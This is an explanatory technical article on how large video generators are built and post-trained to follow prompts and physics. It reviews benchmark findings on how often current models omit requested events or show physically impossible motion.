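# Aligning large video generators with human intent: scarce feedback, high-dimensional video, and persistent physical and instruction errors

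## How does a large video generator work, and what does it mean to align one?

A video generator produces a short clip from a text prompt, a still image or both. Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedance are well-known commercial examples, and HunyuanVideo, Wan and Kandinsky have versions that anyone can download. Most large generators are diffusion transformers, in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, turns random noise into a video step by step. These models learn from millions or billions of captioned clips. Their output can pass for film footage, but it also contains events that could not happen and often leaves out things the prompt asked for. Developers try to correct both faults after the main training, using human preferences, models that imitate those preferences, and checks for physical errors.

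### From a prompt to a clip

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (Kandinsky Lab, 2026) describes a current open generator in enough detail to follow a prompt from start to finish, such as one that asks for someone to turn the key switch on a desk lamp and for the lamp to light. The larger of the generator's two versions has 29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and makes five-second clips with sound. About 19 billion of those parameters belong to the part that makes the picture.

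Two text encoders first turn the prompt into numbers. One is Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also handles images, and the other is CLIP, a smaller network trained to match pictures with captions. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (Step-Video Team, 2025) explains why its 30-billion-parameter generator uses a similar pair. A CLIP-type encoder produces output that lines up well with visual content but accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a language model can take in a long, detailed prompt.

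The generator works on compressed video, called latents, because raw video has too many pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses video into latents and a decoder that turns latents back into pixels. In Kandinsky, 121 frames become 31 latent frames, each an eighth of the original height and width, with 16 numbers at every position instead of three colour values. The Step-Video Team compresses more, by a factor of 16 in height and width and 8 in time. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training, that compression makes fine temporal detail less accessible, so precise motion becomes harder to control later.

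The encoder is used mainly during training, to convert real clips into latents. When the user supplies only a text prompt, the encoder isn't needed, and the model starts from random noise in the shape of a latent video. If the user supplies an image, the encoder converts it into a latent frame, and the model generates the rest of the clip around it.

Next, the model cuts the latent video into patches of two by two positions. Each patch becomes a token that carries its position in time, height and width. A five-second clip at 768 by 512 pixels becomes about 48,000 tokens, which pass through 60 transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention lets video tokens exchange information, so a hand in one frame can affect how a lamp looks two seconds later. Cross-attention brings in the encoded prompt, and a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. The Step-Video Team lets every token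 attend to every other across both space and time. Designs that use less compute handle space and time separately, but the team saw smoother and more consistent motion with full attention.

### Rectified flow

The transformer's job is to remove noise, and most current generators learn it through rectified flow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, write the path between a clip and noise as

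$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $x_0$ is the latent of a real clip, $x_1$ is random noise of the same shape, and $t$ is the noise level, between 0 and 1. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture $x_t$ is three quarters clip and one quarter noise. The path is a straight line, so the direction of travel along it is the same everywhere: $v = x_1 - x_0$, the velocity. Training teaches the network to predict that velocity from the mixture:

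$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1}\left[\,\lVert v - v_\theta(x_t, t, y)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $v_\theta$ for its prediction and $y$ for the prompt. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over all the numbers in the latent, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that sum over random draws of clip, noise and noise level.

The network receives only the mixture, which many different clips could have produced. The prediction that minimizes squared error is therefore the average of the possible velocities. Close to pure noise, almost any clip that fits the prompt is possible, so the prediction is vague, but it sharpens as the noise decreases.

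Generation runs along the path from noise to clip. The sampler starts at $t = 1$ with pure noise, asks the network for a velocity, takes a small step against it, and repeats:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_t, t, y)$$

(The Step-Video Team counts time the other way, with noise at 0 and the clip at 1, which flips the signs.) The full Kandinsky model evaluates its network 100 times per clip. Many samplers also strengthen the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer leaves out the caption for some samples so the network learns to predict with and without a prompt. Kandinsky's pretraining does this for one sample in ten in most stages. The sampler then amplifies the difference between the two predictions.

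When $t$ reaches 0, the decoder turns the finished latent into frames of 864 by 480 pixels, and a separate model can enlarge them to full HD.

### What an aligned generator does

Li and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which a model's behaviour conforms to desired objectives in use. In plain words, an aligned generator produces what the user meant. For video this has four parts:

- **Prompt adherence:** the video shows what the prompt asked for.
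- **Physical plausibility:** the events shown could happen in the real world.
- **Motion quality:** movement is smooth and coherent, and there is enough of it.
- **Visual quality:** the picture is sharp, well composed and free of defects.

Li and colleagues also count safety, such as the refusal of harmful requests, which is a subject of its own.

Physical plausibility belongs on the list even though users rarely ask for it in a prompt. A user who asks for a lamp to light takes it for granted. But a user may also want a cartoon or a dream that doesn't follow real physics. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), a paper on generating video through code, allows for this by scoring plausibility under the physical rules intended for the task.

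A video can fail to follow its prompt without breaking any physical law. Suppose the generator answers the lamp prompt with a crisp, steady shot of a desk lamp that nobody touches. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores prompt adherence and physics separately, counts the missing turn of the key against prompt adherence. It marks the physical check on the lamp's response as "not shown" because nobody turns the key. If someone had turned the key and the lamp had stayed dark, the clip would have failed that check.

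A clip can also follow the instruction and still be physically wrong. One of their prompts asks for mustard and ketchup to be stirred together on a plate until the mixture turns orange. In one clip the sauces are stirred, but a small squirt of ketchup becomes a full bowl, and the spoon jumps to a new place between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds. Interpreting the prompt better would not have prevented these errors.

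Some failures can be classified as either physical errors or instruction errors. Another prompt asks for a finger to press the button on a toy fire engine and for the roof lights to start flashing. In the clip that Chen and colleagues show, the light is on from the first frame, but the finger doesn't arrive until 2.30 seconds. The effect comes before its cause, which is a physical error, but a strict reader could also call it an instruction error because the lights never "start" flashing. The untouched lamp can also be classified either way. In *Coda-DaVinci*, a plausible static scene can score highly on physics, and the omission counts as an instruction-following error. Chen and colleagues exclude a clip from their physics average if it never shows the event, but they argue that omitting the event is also a failure of physical commonsense, because the prompt specified the outcome. Separate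 scores are still more useful, because a single score would hide which fault the clip had.

Physical plausibility is more often confused with motion quality than with prompt adherence. Liu and colleagues had annotators label visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, but not physics. Kandinsky Lab asks its raters a single question about realistic motion and physics, and covers objects that suddenly disappear in a separate question about artifacts. A video of a ball gliding smoothly through a table top has good motion quality, even though the event is physically impossible. A higher motion score is therefore weak evidence that a generator has become more physically accurate.

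The four goals can also conflict. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, trained with separate rewards for video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion and text alignment. More weight on text alignment sometimes made videos look less natural, and too much weight on motion or aesthetics produced attractive videos that followed the prompt less well.

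### The stages of training

Developers usually train a generator in four stages, which the survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) lists as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with reward modelling, and distillation. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

Pretraining supplies nearly all of the generator's knowledge of how things look and move. The Step-Video Team used 3.8 billion captioned images and 2 billion captioned videos. They trained the model first on images, to teach it concepts and spatial relations, then on low-resolution video, to teach it motion, and then on higher-resolution video. The velocity loss is the only objective. Li and colleagues note that pretrained models fit the likelihood of the data, not its usefulness to people, so they tend to produce something like the average web video, with its blur and static scenes.

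Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but different data. Kandinsky Lab had experts select 4,663 scenes for visual quality and 7,686 for synchronising picture and sound, compared with 20 million scenes in its pretraining set. The lab fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of 11 subject areas, such as animals or food, then averaged the copies' parameters. SFT makes output cleaner and more consistent. Xue and colleagues use it to remove the worst and most frequent failures and provide a stable starting point for the next stage, but do not expect it to solve alignment.

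In preference or reward training, the generator learns from judgments of its own videos. The main methods are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of videos labelled to show the better one, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces videos that score above their group's average. Kandinsky Lab generated ten videos for each prompt, scored them with eight reward terms, and adjusted a small add-on with 0.69% of the model's parameters. Raters then preferred the result to the SFT version on visual quality, motion realism and prompt following. However, only two of the eight terms score the picture by itself, and none specifically checks physics. The raters' motion question also covers physics, so their answers cannot show whether motion or physics improved.

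Distillation makes the generator faster. A "student" model learns to follow the path of the full model, its "teacher", in a few large steps instead of many. Kandinsky Lab cut the number of network evaluations from 100 to 10, and the time to generate a five-second clip on one H100 processor fell from 351.5 to 87.8 seconds. Copying the path alone left the videos too smooth, but a second round of training on real videos restored texture. For clips made from text, raters found no significant difference between the fast and the full model on any criterion. However, distillation doesn't fix misalignment, because a student that copies the teacher's path also copies its physically impossible events.

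The order varies a little. Xue and colleagues add a step before distillation in which a language model learns to rewrite the user's prompt, which improves the output without changing the generator.

### The shared objective

Preference training usually uses preference pairs, each consisting of two videos for one prompt and a label marking one as better or the two as tied. Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 of these pairs, using 12 generators and 16,000 prompts. A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any new video a score. A judge is an automatic evaluator that rates videos, usually a vision-language model, which takes in images or video together with text. The same network can serve as a reward model when training maximises its score and as a judge when someone uses it to measure results.

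Most of the methods share one goal, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid y)}\left[\,r(x_0, y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p_\theta(x_0 \mid y)\,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid y)\,\right]$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over the videos $x_0$ that the generator produces for prompts $y$. In the second term, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new generator's distribution of videos differs from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

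The penalty is needed because the reward only estimates what people want. A reward model is trained on a limited set of videos, and its scores are unreliable for videos unlike those. Without the penalty, training can lead the generator to produce clips that score well but look wrong. The penalty also protects the generator's existing strengths that the reward does not measure.

The exact solution of this objective shows how the trade works:

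$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid y) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid y)\,\exp\left(r(x_0, y)/\beta\right)$$

Each video's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. One extra point of reward makes a video about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. This kind of training shifts probability among the videos the generator can already make. If the reference model almost never shows the key turning and the lamp responding, that clip stays rare unless its reward is very high or $\beta$ is very small.

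In practice developers approximate the penalty, and some drop it. Kandinsky Lab penalises the squared difference between the current model's and the frozen SFT model's predictions of the clean video, with a weight of only 0.0001. Xue and colleagues keep a KL term for their prompt-rewriting language model but omit it for the video generator. For the generator, they clip each update so that no single step changes the model much, though many small steps can still move it far from where it started.

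## How often do current generators break physics or miss the prompt?

The best generator tested on PhyRubric-Bench, Chen and colleagues' November 2026 test set, both followed the prompt and kept to plausible physics in a little under half of its clips of simple everyday events. The best open models managed both in about one clip out of six or seven. Results differed on PVBench, an October 2026 benchmark, where the same leading generator followed prompts almost perfectly but got most mechanics wrong.

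### A checklist that comes before the video

PhyRubric-Bench has 245 prompts, each describing one event that fits into about five seconds. Of these, 75 cover mechanics, 50 each cover optics, heat and electricity, and 20 cover acoustics. The clips are silent, so the acoustics prompts describe visible effects of sound, such as paper flapping on a loudspeaker. Each prompt states a trigger and its outcome but not how the outcome unfolds. Because the outcome is stated, a video that doesn't show it can't be excused as a creative choice. The prompts include people only when the human body is part of the physics, because generators often distort bodies.

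Every prompt has its own checklist, which a language model drafts and human reviewers correct before anyone watches a video. On average it has five items on prompt adherence and seven on physics. Primary adherence items cover the main objects and events, and secondary items cover details such as "slowly", the starting state and the order of events. A clip that meets every item scores 5. It scores 4 if it misses only secondary items, 3 if it misses one primary item, 2 if it misses several, and 1 if it is unrelated to the prompt.

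The physics items list visible signs of an error, and each has a severity. In the desk lamp example, a hand that passes through the base is a fatal error. A lamp that stays dark after the key turns is a core error, a lit lamp that leaves the desk dark is a major one, and a shade that changes colour is a minor one. The score is

$$\mathrm{PC} = \max\Big(1,\ \min_{i \in F} c(s_i) - \max(0,\ h-1)\Big)$$

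where $F$ is the set of failed items and $s_i$ the severity of item $i$. The cap $c$ is 1 for a fatal error, 2 for core, 3 for major and 4 for minor, and $h$ counts the failures that are major or worse. A clip with no failures scores 5. If the lamp lights but leaves the desk dark, and also slides sideways as the key turns, it has two major errors and scores 3 − 1 = 2. The items cover only the direction and order of changes, never their speed or size, so a ball that falls too slowly can still pass.

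Ten generators each made one video per prompt, with the wording unchanged. Safety filters refused 17 requests, which left 2,433 videos. An AI agent gave a first verdict on every item, and three reviewers checked each verdict against the video without knowing which generator had made it. They changed 2.8% of the adherence verdicts and 5.6% of the physics verdicts, and most of the physics changes added an error the agent had missed. Since the reviewers started from the agent's verdicts, they may have overlooked some of the same brief errors, so the true rate of physics errors could be slightly higher than reported.

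### What the ten generators got wrong

A clip passes if it scores at least 4 on both scales. The pass rates below are averages over the five areas of physics. The last two columns cover only clips that show enough of the event to judge its physics.

| Generator | Passes both (%) | Never shows the event (%) | Effect missing or mistimed (%) | Objects appear, vanish or multiply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
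| Seedance 2.5 | 44.2 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| Veo 3.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 14.9 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 8.6 |
| Wan2.2-T2V-A14B | 14.9 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 10.7 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 6.7 | 32.5 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 4.1 | 44.5 | 22.1 | 22.8 |

Averaging by area gives the 20 acoustics prompts as much weight as the 75 on mechanics. If every video counts equally, Seedance passes about 46% of the time and Veo about 40%. Wan2.2-T2V-A14B (17%) also moves ahead of HunyuanVideo-1.5 (16%), so the order of those two open models means little. The commercial generators lead by a wide margin under both weightings.

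The most common physical error, at 24.0% of all violations, is an effect that doesn't follow its trigger or comes at the wrong time. Objects that appear from nothing, vanish, jump or multiply make up another 20.4%. Few clips had only small errors. Of the clips whose physics the reviewers could judge, 52.9% had no violation and 40.8% scored only 1 or 2.

A table tennis clip from Wan2.2-T2V-A14B is a typical bad case. The prompt described a serve in which the ball crosses the net, bounces once and drops off the far end. In the clip, a ball rises over the net, but from 1.3 seconds on, other balls appear and disappear around the table. The reviewers gave the clip 3 for adherence and 1 for physics.

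The two common errors are objects that appear, vanish or multiply, and missing consequences. Better generators have reduced the first far more than the second. It affects 33.3% of the judged clips from CogVideoX1.5-5B, the worst of the ten generators, but only 5.2% of Seedance's. Missing consequences vary less between generators, from about 11% to 22% of clips. They are much more frequent where the cause is invisible, affecting 44.4% of acoustics clips and 24.6% of electricity clips, compared with 9.1% of mechanics clips.

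### Clips that never show the event

A quarter of the videos never show the requested event. Chen and colleagues call this "avoidance", though the term shouldn't be taken to imply intent. Given a prompt describing a phone slipping off a balcony rail into a swimming pool, Seedance generated a phone that tips over at about one second and hits the water at 2.7 seconds, while CogVideoX1.5-5B generated one that lies on the rail for the whole clip. Most clips that omit the event still contain some movement. Sometimes the outcome is present from the first frame, such as a toy fish already hanging from a magnet, and sometimes a related action replaces the requested one.

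Earlier benchmarks rated the physics of every clip, so a phone lying still on a rail would get a high score. When Chen and colleagues put the clips that avoided the event back into the physics average, every open model gained between 0.16 and 0.59 points on the five-point scale. Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B would then rank second for physics, above Veo 3.1, even though its pass rate on both criteria ranks eighth out of ten. A physics score therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of clips that show the event.

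In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to overall plausibility scores. Their benchmark uses eight yes/no questions for each scene, such as whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato then separates. When they replaced these with one general question about plausibility, the accuracy of all three automatic judges fell to chance.

### Is prompt adherence the main bottleneck?

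Chen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the physics is usually right once a generator shows the whole event. Of all the videos, 25.0% never show the event and 52.2% show it incompletely. Another 5.9% show it fully but break physics, and 16.9% pass on both. The fully shown events are the last two groups together, so the share of them with plausible physics is

$$\frac{16.9}{16.9 + 5.9} = \frac{16.9}{22.8} \approx 74.1\%$$

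This figure does not estimate the pass rate that generators would reach if they always followed the prompt, because about half of the passing clips come from Seedance and Veo, which made only a fifth of the videos. The incomplete clips also have worse physics. The published shares imply that only 44% to 53% of them score 4 or more.

The scoring rules also exclude many physical errors from the calculation. If the key turns and the lamp stays dark, the clip fails both the physics check and the primary adherence item that the lamp must light. Its adherence score is then 3 at best, so it counts as "shown incompletely" and is excluded from the 22.8%. Missing effects like this belong to the most common type of physical error, but they can hardly ever count against the 74.1%.

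A follow-up experiment tested more directly what happens when adherence improves. A language model rewrote 100 prompts on which Wan2.2-T2V-A14B had done badly, using a description of what had gone wrong with each. The share of clips that passed on adherence rose from 11% to 31%, compared with 18% when the generator tried the original prompt again. The share that passed on both adherence and physics rose from 6% to 18%, so poor adherence had been holding this generator back. However, the physics pass rate was 51% both before and after the rewrite.

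### Physics as measured quantities

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, measures physics numerically wherever possible. It tested six generators on 600 prompts, each in a text version and a version with a starting image, and scored the resulting ten-second clips on up to 46 dimensions, 25 of them physical. Specialised vision models measure 17 of the physical dimensions numerically, a vision-language model rates four, and the other four combine both methods.

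Momentum shows how a measurement becomes a score. One vision model outlines the colliding objects and another tracks them in three dimensions. The prompt states the ratio of their masses, so the evaluator can compute the momentum $p$ and compare it with the value $\hat{p}$ that conservation requires:

$$e = \frac{\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert}{\lVert p \rVert}$$

An error below 0.30 earns 5 points, below 0.60 earns 4, below 1.00 earns 3 and below 2.00 earns 2. Anything larger earns 1. The team averages the scores and rescales the result from 1–5 to 0–100.

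With text prompts, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 for fidelity to the prompt's conditions and 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws. These scores are rescaled averages, not pass rates, and 30.0 corresponds to 2.2 points out of 5. Mechanics scores for the six generators ranged from 18.7 to Seedance's 30.0. Adding a starting image raised Seedance's fidelity score to 96.8 but did not improve its mechanics score, which was 29.0.

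### Why the two benchmarks point in different directions

The results differ partly because each team tested different generators. Eight of the ten in PhyRubric-Bench are open models, and they lower the average adherence score. The two commercial models have similar averages for adherence and physics: Seedance scores 3.77 on adherence and 3.99 on physics, and Veo scores 3.68 and 3.57. *RoboJudge* (2026), which uses an automatic judge to score robot videos from 17 generators, finds a similar split. The nine models with the highest overall scores all do worse on physics than on following instructions, while six of the other eight do worse on following instructions.

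Both teams tested Seedance, however, so the choice of models can't explain its results. A second reason is that the 92.2 leaves out the action. That score covers the subject, its attributes, spatial relations, style, exclusions such as "no people", the scene and the camera. Chen, Li and colleagues score actions in a separate category, where Seedance's average for doing what the prompt asked falls to 4.00 out of 5. Wan2.2-T2V-A14B drops much more, from 3.9 for conditions to 2.15 for actions. The same model averages 2.84 for adherence in PhyRubric-Bench, where the event is a primary item. The two benchmarks therefore agree better on actions than their headline results suggest.

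The physics scores also measure different things. A reviewer in PhyRubric-Bench checks whether a ball falls and in what direction, while PVBench's evaluators check whether its speed and energy are right. A clip can look fine to an ordinary viewer and still fail PVBench's test. In PVBench, a vision-language model rated Seedance 4.95 out of 5 for physical commonsense, but Seedance's measured energy conservation averaged 1.90. This comparison is weakened by the tendency of vision-language models to give high marks. They also produced the ratings behind the 92.2, so some of the gap between 92.2 and 30.0 comes from comparing a lenient judge with a strict measurement.

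Chen, Li and colleagues set the scoring thresholds by hand. For rotation, an error below 0.10 radians per second (about 6 degrees per second) earns full marks, and an error above 1 radian per second earns the minimum. With text or image prompts, every generator averages between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5. Perhaps they all get rotation badly wrong, but tracking noise or an unrealistic threshold would give the same result. The combined score for all physical dimensions has a rank correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, which supports the ordering of the clips but can't show that the thresholds are right. Scoring real footage would help to show whether the generators or the measurement caused the low rotation scores.

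PVBench is therefore good evidence that even the best generator is weaker at mechanics than at general motion and geometry, but the score of 30.0 is a poor measure of how often a viewer would notice errors in mechanics. The PhyRubric-Bench pass rates are a better measure.

### Nine dances that no generator performed

Both benchmarks use short events with an obvious outcome. Some instructions are harder to follow because they specify exactly how a person should move. In *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), the US newsroom The Markup asked Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 for one clip of each of nine dances, including the Macarena, the Mashed Potato and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians. A figure dances in 35 of the 36 clips, but none shows the requested dance.

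Many of the clips are otherwise convincing. Only 11 had faults in motion or appearance, such as a head turning separately from its body or limbs that dissolve and re-form. A choreographer called Veo's attempt at a modern dance exercise "staggeringly lifelike", though it was the wrong movement. In the companion article, The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), a teacher of Jalisco folklórico found no proper footwork, posture or skirt movement in the clips of her dance, but said she might not notice the flaws while scrolling through social media. Someone who doesn't know the dance may not notice that a clip failed to follow the prompt.

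The Markup also tried detailed step-by-step instructions, but these did not make the dances more accurate. Prompt rewriting had helped Wan2.2-T2V-A14B include events it had left out, but an exact sequence of body movements appears to be harder to produce. The test was small, and one reviewer made most of the judgments. The newsroom had also edited all the prompts to suit Sora's guidelines, which may have put the other three generators at a disadvantage. Even so, 36 failures out of 36 are hard to attribute to chance. Visible faults had become rarer, since similar tests in late 2024 produced more impossible limb movements than these did in late 2025.

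### Newer generators

The newest commercial model in PhyRubric-Bench is Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance Seed announced on 31 July 2026 in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A Chinese trade-press comparison from November 2026, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* ("Tested: want to make AI video but don't know which model to use?"), lists later releases from rivals, including Vidu Q4 Preview and the full release of Kling 4.0 in October and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November. Neither PhyRubric-Bench nor PVBench covers these three models or Alibaba's Wan 3.0.

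More specialised tests give some idea of how the newer models perform. *LabInstruct* (2026) tests eight generators on laboratory procedures, giving them a starting image and a written instruction for each task. Wan 3.0 scored about 67 out of 100 for carrying out the action correctly and about 94 for physical plausibility. The physics score is probably too high, because the automatic judge worked from four frames per second and could easily miss an object that vanishes for a moment. The sampling rate is less likely to explain the low action score, because a wrong or missing step usually stays visible for longer.

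These models also make instruction errors when editing existing footage. In examples from *HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026), Kling 4.0 was asked to change only the background but also changed the person's clothes. Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 were asked to change only the person's identity but also copied clothing from the reference picture.

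## Why does pretraining leave these errors in place?

Many physical errors persist because pretraining rewards a generator for matching the numerical values of real footage, and a ball that vanishes for half a second barely affects that match. Instruction errors come more from captions that omit or invent details, combinations that are rare in the training data, and the way the network uses the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether more data and larger models will fix the physical errors or whether the training objective or architecture has to change.

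### What the loss rewards

No term in the velocity loss refers to objects, contact or causes, and a small object contributes little to the total error. For example, a five-second Kandinsky clip at 768 by 512 pixels has about 190,000 latent positions (31 frames of 96 by 64). A ball 40 pixels wide covers about 25 positions in each latent frame. If the network gets the ball wrong for half a second (three latent frames), the error affects 75 positions, or 0.04% of the total. Even if the squared error there is ten times the average, the loss rises by only about 0.35%. A slightly worse prediction of the background texture raises the loss just as much, though a viewer would notice the error in the ball first.

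Pretraining also computes the loss separately for each velocity prediction. It never checks whether the full chain of predictions produces a finished clip with an error, such as a ball passing through a table.

In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) tested how much the order of frames affects the loss. They took 35,000 training videos, shuffled the frames in a copy of each, added noise, and compared a 4-billion-parameter generator's loss on the two versions. A network that relies on temporal order should do much worse on the shuffled copy. For roughly the first 60 of 100 generation steps, counting from pure noise, shuffling barely changed the loss, although those steps determine the coarse motion. The team then fine-tuned the generator to predict optical flow (how far each pixel moves between frames) as well as the picture. After that, shuffling raised the loss sharply, so the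 network could detect the disorder once its training objective included motion.

Still, the ordinary pretraining objective captures something about physics. *Proprio* (2026) pairs real videos with generated counterparts that contain a physical failure, and measures the generator's denoising error on both. The error was lower on the real video in 82.2% of pairs. Generated clips can also differ from real ones in texture, so physics may not explain the whole difference.

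### Simulated balls and bars

With real footage it is hard to tell whether a generator has learned a law or is reproducing similar clips, because the training set is too large to search for near matches. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training small generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes. Their first experiments used a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball falling along a parabola. The generator received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. Software then located the balls by colour and computed the error

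$$e = \frac{1}{N\,|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

where $v_t^i$ is the velocity of ball $i$ in frame $t$ of the generated clip, $\hat{v}_t^i$ is its true velocity in the simulator, $N$ is the number of balls and $T$ is the set of usable frames.

Larger models and more data reduced the error for speeds and sizes within the training range. For constant motion, it fell from 0.022, with 22.5 million parameters and 30,000 videos, to 0.012, with 310 million parameters and 3 million videos. That is close to the 0.010 error that the measuring software alone produces. Outside that range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times higher. More data didn't reliably help there. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

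New combinations of familiar objects gave a more encouraging result. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and hit each other. Each scene used four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations, and they kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the largest model's test clips physically abnormal when it was trained on six combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure was 24%, so model size mattered too. The number of training videos also grew with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the improvement may have come from more variety, more videos, or both.

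Another experiment did separate them. The team trained a generator only on very slow and very fast balls, then gave it frames of a ball at medium speed. The generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards a trained range, which breaks the law of inertia. When the team added some of the missing speeds without increasing the number of training videos, the generator handled the speeds still missing much better.

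That drift towards the training data is the main evidence for what Kang and colleagues call case-based behaviour, in which the generator imitates the closest training example. In another test, the team trained the generator only on fast-moving balls and mirrored the videos so that some balls went left and others right. Given a slow ball moving right, the generator sometimes made it reverse direction. When the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, the generator turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls right after the given frames, in all 1,400 test cases. By pairing attributes in this way, the team found that the generator preserved colour most reliably, followed by size, velocity and shape.

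These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the scenes have no text, texture or depth, so the error figures don't apply to Veo or Seedance. An everyday prompt, such as a phone falling into a pool, mostly combines familiar objects and motions, so the result on new combinations is probably the better guide. The failure outside the range matters more for unusual speeds, sizes or materials.

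### What later studies confirmed and changed

Testing full-size generators in the same way is difficult. *PhysWeep* (2026) looks for case-based behaviour in open models by varying one physical quantity at a time. With LTX-Video, 110 attempts to generate a pendulum swinging outside the chosen range produced only one clip that passed the paper's checks, too few to tell whether the model was imitating examples or following a general rule.

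*Apple-π* (2026) reports less encouraging results on combinations. It tests video models on gravity, momentum and inertia separately, and then on sequences where the outcome of one law becomes the starting point for the next. The models generally did worse on the sequences. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

Kang and colleagues could judge only the output, but Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked inside three open generators with 1.3 to 2 billion parameters. They took real test videos of possible and impossible events, ran the sampler backwards from each clip to noise, and recorded the activity of every transformer block along the way. They then trained linear classifiers on that activity to tell possible events from impossible ones. For the smallest generator, a version of Wan, the classifiers averaged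 81.27% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for the same test on V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict video features. On the compressed latents alone, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, so the information that separates possible from impossible events must arise inside the transformer.

*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) also finds that a linear classifier can predict a clip's plausibility from a generator's middle layers, even under substantial noise. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so its success shows that the layers contain this information, but the generator may make little use of it when producing a clip. That would reconcile these findings with the shuffling experiment, in which frame order had little effect on the loss at high noise.

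### Why generators miss the prompt

During pretraining, the caption is the only information the network gets about what a prompt means, and the loss treats every caption as correct. If a clip shows someone switching on a lamp but the caption mentions only a desk lamp, the network learns to associate that caption with an event it doesn't mention. If the caption also mentions a cat that isn't in the clip, the network learns to sometimes ignore the word "cat".

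Most captions now come from vision-language models, which make both kinds of mistake. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* states that invented details in captions make training unstable and weaken instruction following. The model's developers used their own captioning model to write a short and a detailed caption for each clip, and they also kept some original video titles. To remove mismatches, they used CLIP to compare eight frames with the caption and averaged the eight similarity scores. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so this filter can't catch a caption that puts events in the wrong order.

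The Step-Video developers also compared their generator with an unnamed commercial rival that followed instructions better. They attribute this to the rival's captioning model and to more human effort on its post-training labels. This is their best guess about a competitor's training, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the captions.

Even with accurate captions, models struggle with combinations that are rare in the training data. The Step-Video developers report that their model and other leading generators struggle to put an elephant and a penguin in one video, because few training clips contain such pairs. Similarly, Kang and colleagues saw a sharp improvement when they trained on more combinations. Ordinary data cleaning could make the shortage worse. The Step-Video developers sorted their clips into more than 120,000 clusters and discarded clips far from the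 centre of their cluster, which may have removed some unusual pairings.

Sequences of actions also fail because the short captions cover only the main subject and action, so they provide little training in the order of events. The developers also found that cross-attention sometimes concentrates on one object or action. The rest of the prompt then has little influence, and the clip can lack an object or stop partway through a sequence. Repeating the missing object's name in the prompt fixed some of these clips, so in those cases the generator could already draw the object, and the fault lay in how it used the prompt.

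### Will scale be enough?

*Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) takes the optimistic view that generators learn physical principles implicitly from massive amounts of video. Its example is a Veo 3 clip of a basketball bouncing downstairs with plausible gravity, momentum and deformation. The simulated scenes are better evidence for this view, since scale nearly eliminated errors inside the training range and greatly reduced them on new combinations. The signals inside the network also emerged without any training objective about physics. If training covers enough of the world, few ordinary prompts will fall outside the training range.

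Step-Video also had room for more training. Its reported loss was still falling in every pretraining stage, and it had trained on 27.3 million video samples at its higher resolution, compared with 73.8 million for Meta's Movie Gen. But a lower loss is weak evidence of better physics, since Step-Video's loss also dropped suddenly whenever its developers switched to cleaner footage.

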